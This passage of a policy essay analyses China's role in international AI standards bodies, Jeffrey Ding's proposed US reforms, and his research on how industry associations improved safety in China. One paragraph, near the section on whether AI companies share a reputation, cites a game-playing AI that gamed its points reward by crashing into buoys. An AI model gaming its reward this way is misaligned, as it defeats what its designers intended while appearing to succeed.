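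China's formal voting weight has fallen, from one of 19 full members in May 2018 to one of 49 in September 2025. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (December 2025) says China leads a second working group, on data. SC 42's September list names an American, David Boyd, as that group's convener, so either the post changed hands in the autumn or the report is mistaken.

### Chinese proposals that became standards

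By December 2025 Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 documents and were leading five more, SESEC reports. The published ones cover:

- a process for managing data quality;
- the controllability of automated AI systems;
- measuring how well machine-learning systems classify things;
- an architecture for knowledge engineering, which organizes facts for machines to use;
- an overview of computing devices for machine learning;
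- an overview of computational approaches to AI.

These documents show that Chinese proposals can get through the full process, which submission counts cannot show. They are also modest, since only the ones on data quality and knowledge engineering are full international standards. The two overviews are technical reports, which contain no requirements, and the other two are technical specifications, which ISO and IEC use for work still under development. The Chinese-led list does not include the committee's best-known standard, which covers AI management systems.

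Four of the six came from Working Group 5, which China convenes. This bears on Ding's remark that nobody had shown that Chinese-led groups favor Chinese proposals. Favoritism could explain the pattern, but it could be explained equally well by Chinese experts concentrating on a subject they know and leading the group for the same reason. We would need to know how many Chinese and foreign proposals the group rejected to tell which explanation is right. The topics also count against the 2018 prediction that China would contribute mainly to standards for products and applications.

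Another Chinese-led project, on managing the risks of generative AI, is a test of Ding's hope that participation would bring Chinese and international standards closer. Experts from Alibaba Cloud contribute to the international text and are the main drafters of a parallel Chinese proposal. At the December meeting, one of them said the Chinese version would borrow the international framework, but the international specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. SESEC expects the Chinese version to differ too much to count even as a modified adoption. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the Chinese version before the international text was finished.

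Similarly, China's October 2025 standard on AI risk management draws on SC 42's guidance but adds its own scoring system. A company that follows the international guidance may have already done much of the work but would still have to meet separate Chinese criteria. Participation has brought shared concepts, which is less than the harmonization Ding hoped for.

The numbers are larger for information technology as a whole. China drove the release of 69 standards in JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, in the five years from 2021, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting* (2025). At JTC 1's November 2025 meeting in Chengdu, China promoted a new temporary group on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain. SESEC names a Chinese expert, Pan Gang, as the group's convener. China had also hosted a meeting in Beijing in 2018 and gained the lead of one exploratory group there.

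The most lopsided figure comes from the ITU, where China led 96 of 100 standards in the group on multimedia applications of AI, by CESI's count. The figure covers more than submissions, so Ding's point about early rejection doesn't explain it. But Sheehan and Feldgoise report that many companies have stopped following the ITU's standards or taking part in its work, so a better test of China's influence is whether anyone outside China builds products to these standards.

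### Outside the committees

Many of the most important AI standards spread through use by developers rather than through a committee. CESI lists several from American companies, including CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and MCP, a protocol that connects AI models to outside tools. Chinese strategists hope to gain influence the same way. In ChinaTalk's *China's AI Gambit*, the Chinese researcher Liu Shaoshan argues that the standards exported along with AI systems will be key to projecting power, and he makes open-source software central to the plan.

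Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin (2025), in *Strategic technology competition revisited*, find that Chinese policy has moved toward standards led by firms and open-source projects, partly because international bodies have become more skeptical of Chinese proposals. They describe China's standards effort as "still stumbling to go global", held back by weak basic research and limited access to advanced chips and Western markets. They also think that the recent American turn away from a rules-based order gives China an opportunity.

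AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, could make AI more like 5G, because agents from different companies need common protocols to work together. In 2026, China published a series of guidance documents on connecting agents. SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* reports that at a meeting that June, an industry ministry official called for aligning this work with international standards and promoting Chinese standards globally. This need for common protocols weakens Toner's claim that AI has little need for shared standards, but Chinese companies do not have the decisive lead in agents that they had in 5G.

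Chinese officials and firms see weaknesses in China's own position. On April 8, 2026, CESI held a symposium in Beijing on international AI standards, with more than 30 senior figures from Huawei, Alibaba, SenseTime and other organizations, as well as officials from three government bodies. They discussed the difficulties of Chinese AI companies expanding abroad, which face gaps in alignment with international standards, adapt poorly to foreign rules and coordinate badly between technical standards and industrial use. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) reports that participants concluded standards had become critical for access to overseas markets. Chinese companies would not have these difficulties if they dictated the rules, so the symposium supports Ding's warning against overstating China's role.

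China's diplomacy on AI has grown beyond standards. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for AI, which includes data standards, and proposed a world AI cooperation organization. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) describes China's shift from exporting infrastructure and its technical standards toward reshaping the norms and institutions of AI governance, while the United States withdraws from many of the same forums. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) warn that the spread of Beijing's regulatory standards would make it easier for Chinese companies to export AI models and would raise costs for American companies.

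This diplomacy could eventually give China the influence it has not gained through SC 42, since governments that copy Chinese rules may also require the standards behind them. Basu finds that developing countries have so far used some Chinese AI products and attended Chinese training seminars, but have not endorsed Beijing's wider vision or backed its proposed institutions.

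## What does Ding think other countries and industry should do?

In 2021 Ding advised the US government to help American experts and companies take part in standard-setting, but not to direct it. Ding's 2026 study with Dennis Li examines how companies raised safety standards inside China by working through international associations.

### Four modest reforms

Ding's essay in the roundtable by de La Bruyère and colleagues recommends that Washington support experts throughout the standards process and help pay for hosting major meetings. It also recommends that Washington press standards organizations to strengthen anonymous voting and tighten their eligibility rules.

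Support for experts matters because someone who attends a single meeting cannot defend a position through years of later drafts. In AI, however, the United States may not lack experts, since it already has far more in SC 42 than China does. Hosting meetings makes it cheaper for local companies to attend, especially small ones.

Anonymous voting is meant to limit the Chinese government's pressure on Chinese companies. The Federation of American Scientists writes that China coerces its firms to vote as a bloc. With secret ballots, a company could vote for the technology it prefers because officials couldn't check its vote. Lenovo might have avoided the backlash over its 5G vote this way. But the reform only helps in organizations where companies vote. In ISO and IEC, national bodies vote, so a secret ballot would hide China's choice from other countries without protecting any Chinese company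 from pressure.

Ding wants stricter eligibility rules so that "the best technology wins out", but doesn't say what the qualifications should be. A test of technical competence could remove weak proposals, but it could also exclude consumer groups and other independent organizations, whose absence worried Ding, Triolo and Sacks in 2018.

All four ideas come from a 2020 paper by the US-China Business Council, an association of American companies that do business in China. Its members want access to the Chinese market, which may help explain why none of the reforms would shut out Chinese companies.

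### Governments as "blind giants"

Ding argues against copying China's state-led approach and borrows the economist Paul David's description of governments as "blind giants". A government has the most power over a technology early on, when few products exist and a large purchase or an official standard can decide which design spreads, but that is also when it knows least about which design is best. By the time it knows more, the industry is often locked into one design.

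For example, suppose a government had written a standard in 2018 around recurrent neural networks, then a common technique for processing language. Transformers, a design published in 2017, soon replaced them. Companies bound by the standard would have had to keep using a weaker technique until officials revised the text. Ding sees a risk that heavy intervention could lock in a worse standard than companies would have reached by competing.

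ITIF's *Unpacking the Biden Administration’s Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) supports Ding's preference for industry leadership. It says American companies and their experts are the key players because they are skilled at turning innovations into accepted specifications under open, consensus-based rules. China's experience also partly supports this preference, since local subsidies produced many weak proposals.

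But David describes a dilemma, which doesn't by itself favor the market. If officials wait until they understand a technology, companies may already have locked in a bad design. The argument is also strongest when the choice is between technical designs. A government can require companies to keep records of accidents without knowing which kind of neural network will win, and companies may have little reason to agree on such a rule themselves.

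### What others gain when China takes part

Ding argues that Chinese participation in setting international standards can be good for the United States. If Chinese experts help write an international standard, China is more likely to adopt something close to it, and a foreign company can then sell the same product in both markets. To show what is at stake, Ding notes that China's payments for the use of American intellectual property rose from $755 million in 1999 to $8.3 billion in 2017. Those payments cover intellectual property in general, so the increase doesn't show how much harmonized standards contributed.

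Naomi Wilson of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, is less optimistic about access. Wilson told a US congressional commission that China's system had become more open, but some technical committees still kept foreign companies out of decisions and approvals. Where foreigners could take part, China often drafted and approved standards too fast for serious discussion. This often led to "China-unique" standards based on specifications that Chinese companies already used. The separate Chinese text on generative AI risks suggests that this problem has continued, even where Chinese experts lead the international work.

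Refusing to work with Chinese companies also has drawbacks. After the US government put Huawei on an export blacklist in May 2019, American companies were unsure what technical information they could share in meetings that Huawei attended. Ding cites a Reuters report from May 2020 as evidence that these companies fell behind in 5G standard-setting because they stopped developing interoperability protocols with Huawei.

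The government was by then drafting a rule to let them work together on standards again. The policy has since had bipartisan support. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which Ding co-wrote with seven others, notes that the Biden administration created exemptions for American companies to engage with Chinese entities on standards.

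Another benefit is safety. Ding points out that international standards have helped spread cybersecurity practices to almost 160 countries and have supported safety in nuclear power. They could do the same for AI, for instance by requiring audit trails in uses where a failure could hurt people, so that investigators can reconstruct what a system did. AI systems can cause harm far from where they were developed, so a safety rule that left out China's developers would have a large gap.

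Ding had made the wider point in "Balancing Standards", a July 2020 commentary for the National Bureau of Asian Research that compares how China, the United States and other countries weigh competing priorities when they standardize data governance and AI. Around the same time, Ding's newsletter covered China Standards 2035, a Chinese plan for standards in emerging technologies that had alarmed many in Washington. The issue presents a Chinese article that lists blockchain, 5G, AI and smart cities among the plan's key areas and calls such standards the "real key" to competition between the two countries. Ding disagreed with that emphasis, writing in the comment quoted by Finadium's *ChinAI* that there is more to standard-setting "than zero-sum competition between great powers".

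ChinAI issue 124, "China Standards 2035—Coming Soon", is also the source Ding's 2021 essay cites for both the growth in Chinese submissions and the less alarming comparison of committee chairs. Someone who looked only at the growth figure would get a very different impression from Ding's.

### The case for a stronger response

Several American think tanks want more than incremental reform. CSIS's *The United States Needs a National Standards Strategy* calls for investment in research, advanced manufacturing and the workforce, and for a clear and consistent approach to standards. These proposals are compatible with Ding's, since officials can fund research without choosing the standards that come out of it.

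Foundation for American Innovation's *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will* (2025) has a more alarmed tone and cites the New IP proposal of 2019 as a warning. China shelved the proposal after fierce opposition from Western governments, which is good evidence that governments sometimes have to act. But the proposal was made in the ITU, where states are the members, so government opposition was the natural check. The same pressure could do more harm than good in a committee where company engineers do most of the work.

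Ding doubts that a "tech alliance" would hold together on standards. Analysts in the United States, Germany and Japan have proposed one, but companies from all three countries will probably keep deepening their standards partnerships with Chinese firms. A coalition could still work on a narrow question where its members agree, as the opposition to New IP shows. Others favor a coalition of democracies. In the same roundtable as Ding, Koichiro Komiyama and Motohiro Tsuchiya argue that democratic governments must cooperate with technology companies to push back against authoritarian states over the rules of cyberspace. They warn the United States and Japan against confronting China and the companies at the same time.

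The harder challenge to Ding's program is that standards can also spread outside the committees. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that countries that set standards can strengthen their technological lead and keep their companies' edge in global markets. They worry that cheap open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, will entrench Chinese standards as they spread. None of Ding's four reforms would slow the models' spread, which is already under way. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that a growing share of Chinese AI labs' revenue comes from abroad.

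However, using a Chinese model doesn't require adopting a Chinese standard. To make switching easy, many Chinese developers let customers connect to their models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's. These developers are following an American convention, which also makes it easy for customers to switch to a competitor.

Sheehan and Feldgoise name overreaction as one of the two challenges facing standards bodies, along with China's own ambitions. In *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination*, which Ding cites, Wilson urges readers to separate Chinese "posturing and proclamations from real risks". In *US and Chinese Standards Strategies Offer Support for Industry*, Luo and Tomatz add that standards may become less compatible as both governments tie them more closely to political goals. American companies would then have to build separate products for more markets, a cost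 that international standards are supposed to remove.

### How industry associations changed safety in China

In a 2026 study, Ding and Li compare three industries in China: nuclear power from 1987 to 2016, civil aviation from 1990 to 2008, and chemicals from 2002 to 2021. They use interviews, Chinese-language sources and new data to explain how international industry associations raised safety standards there.

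Ding described the puzzle behind this research in an interview with Schmidt Sciences, which funds it. Experts usually expect good safety where a free press and strong democratic institutions can expose companies that hide violations. China lacks these, yet it has a remarkable record in civil aviation and nuclear power and often leads the world on safety measures. While helping India improve its aviation safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration pointed to China as a model.

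Ding and Li distinguish two kinds of association to explain the difference one can make. A *certification club* sets a strict standard and denies its benefits to companies that fall short. ISO 14001, the international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment, works this way. A company hires an auditor and, if it passes, gets a certificate to show customers. The certificate is valuable because some competitors don't have one, so the companies that hold it have little reason to help the others.

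A *reputation collective* admits and helps the weakest companies, because an accident at any one of them would harm all the others. The main example is the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry formed after the Chernobyl disaster. If it expelled a dangerous plant, the plant would keep running, and the other operators would lose their best chance to make it safer.

An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose 100 operators would each lose $50 million if any plant had a serious accident, and the weakest plant has a 2 percent chance of one each year. Halving that risk would save each of the other 99 an expected $500,000 a year, or $49.5 million in total, so together they should be willing to spend up to that much a year on helping a competitor. But each operator benefits whether or not it pays, so they need an association to share the work.

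Such associations also keep their information private. Companies report incidents and performance data to one another, see how they rank and come under pressure from their peers. Ding argues that a poorly run nuclear plant will be more willing to submit its data if only other operators will see it. He says "private naming and shaming" seems to work better than public criticism in these industries. But outsiders can't check whether the pressure works, and Ding acknowledges that the secrecy makes the associations hard to study.

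The evidence is clearer for some of the three industries than for others. In nuclear power, the absence of a disaster in China proves little, because China would probably have had none even if its reactors were only as safe as average. The world's power reactors have had three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in more than 15,000 reactor-years (the total years of operation across all reactors). At that rate, the expected number of accidents in 250 reactor-years, a little more than China had accumulated by 2016, is about 0.05. Smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns, are a better measure because they happen often enough to compare.

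The trend is clearer in aviation. Chinese airlines had a run of deadly crashes in the early 1990s, but none between November 2004 and August 2010. According to Ding, one obstacle was that staff feared being punished if they reported a mistake. The United States had dealt with this by protecting people who report. China instead increased the punishment for failing to report, and achieved similarly rigorous reporting.

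Chemicals are the hardest case for the theory. In the years Ding and Li cover, explosions killed 173 people at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin in 2015 and 78 at a plant in Xiangshui in 2019. Associations may still have raised standards among their members, but the industry has thousands of sites, many run by small local firms that have little contact with foreign companies. China's nuclear industry, by contrast, has only a few operators, which can all belong to the same association.

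There are other possible explanations for China's improvement. Its airlines bought modern aircraft and its power companies imported reactor designs, so some of the safety came from the equipment itself. Foreign regulators also gave advice directly. The Chinese government owns the nuclear operators and the largest airlines and can discipline their managers. The punishment for failing to report looks more like state power than peer pressure. To separate these causes, we would want to know whether the weakest companies improved most after an association reviewed them, and whether similar companies outside the association improved more slowly.

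These explanations are compatible, since an association may identify the problem and a regulator may then force companies to fix it. That would be less encouraging for other countries, because their associations would need a strong local regulator to get the same result.

### Do AI companies share a reputation?

Ding hopes to learn from these industries what would help the United States and China cooperate on AI safety, but is cautious about the comparison. In the Schmidt Sciences interview, Ding says preventive work is hard because nobody has a concrete picture of an AI accident. New safety bodies have usually been created after severe loss of life, as WANO was after Chernobyl, and AI had not had an accident on that scale.

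Ding sees the fear of losing control as common to the industries. His example for AI is a system that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded it for points, and it learned to score by repeatedly crashing into three buoys. A similar mistake in a real application could cause an accident, but we can't infer from the game whether the public would blame one developer or all of them.

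Whether a reputation collective could work depends on the answer. There is some evidence that AI companies share a fate, at least in regulation. Wong and Fedasiuk write that Washington's light-touch approach may be changing since Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could exploit unknown software flaws on an unprecedented scale. New rules would affect Anthropic's competitors too. But the announcement was about a model's abilities, and an accident might have a different effect.

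After an accident, customers could switch to another supplier, which would benefit the other companies. Customers might also blame "Chinese AI" or "American AI" instead of AI in general. A Western company would then do better with a certification club, whose seal distinguishes it from Chinese rivals, than with an association that helps those rivals improve. Airlines compete directly but still cooperate when they expect passengers to fear flying in general. For AI companies to have the same reason to cooperate, the public would have to fear AI in general.

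Two practical problems would remain even then. An association of developers can review a company's own service, but it has no control over someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. Export controls also make it risky for companies to help each other across borders. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the safety pledges companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. In January 2025, the US government put Zhipu on the same blacklist as Huawei. An exemption for standards meetings would not obviously let an American engineer advise Zhipu on testing its models.

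Private peer pressure would also leave out the independent groups that Ding, Triolo and Sacks wanted involved in 2018. An association could reduce this conflict by publishing general lessons from accidents while keeping each company's data confidential.

### Where the two governments already agree

Companies can't settle these legal questions alone, so it matters what Washington and Beijing are willing to discuss. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in 44 government and corporate documents collected in April 2024. Researchers who read both languages marked each passage that dealt with a risk or a way of governing AI. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries' positions overlapped and discussed their judgments to settle any disagreements.

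They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, where it was weak. Both countries are concerned about system reliability, for example, and both support involving many kinds of participants in governance.

The clearest result for standards concerns transparency toward users. The risk management framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, treats transparency as a foundation of accountability and defines it by how much information users get about a system and its outputs. A Chinese safety standard, TC260-003, requires developers to disclose certain information about their models. The two texts could support a common format for describing a model, but agreeing on its legal force would be harder because American companies follow the NIST framework voluntarily.

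The American position on testing relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which called for mechanisms to test and evaluate AI systems before deployment. Many of the American passages in the study came from this order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues expect American engagement in standards bodies to continue under Trump, but note that the new administration avoids the word "safety". It may therefore be more receptive to a proposal for joint work on reliability or measurement than to the same proposal presented as AI safety.
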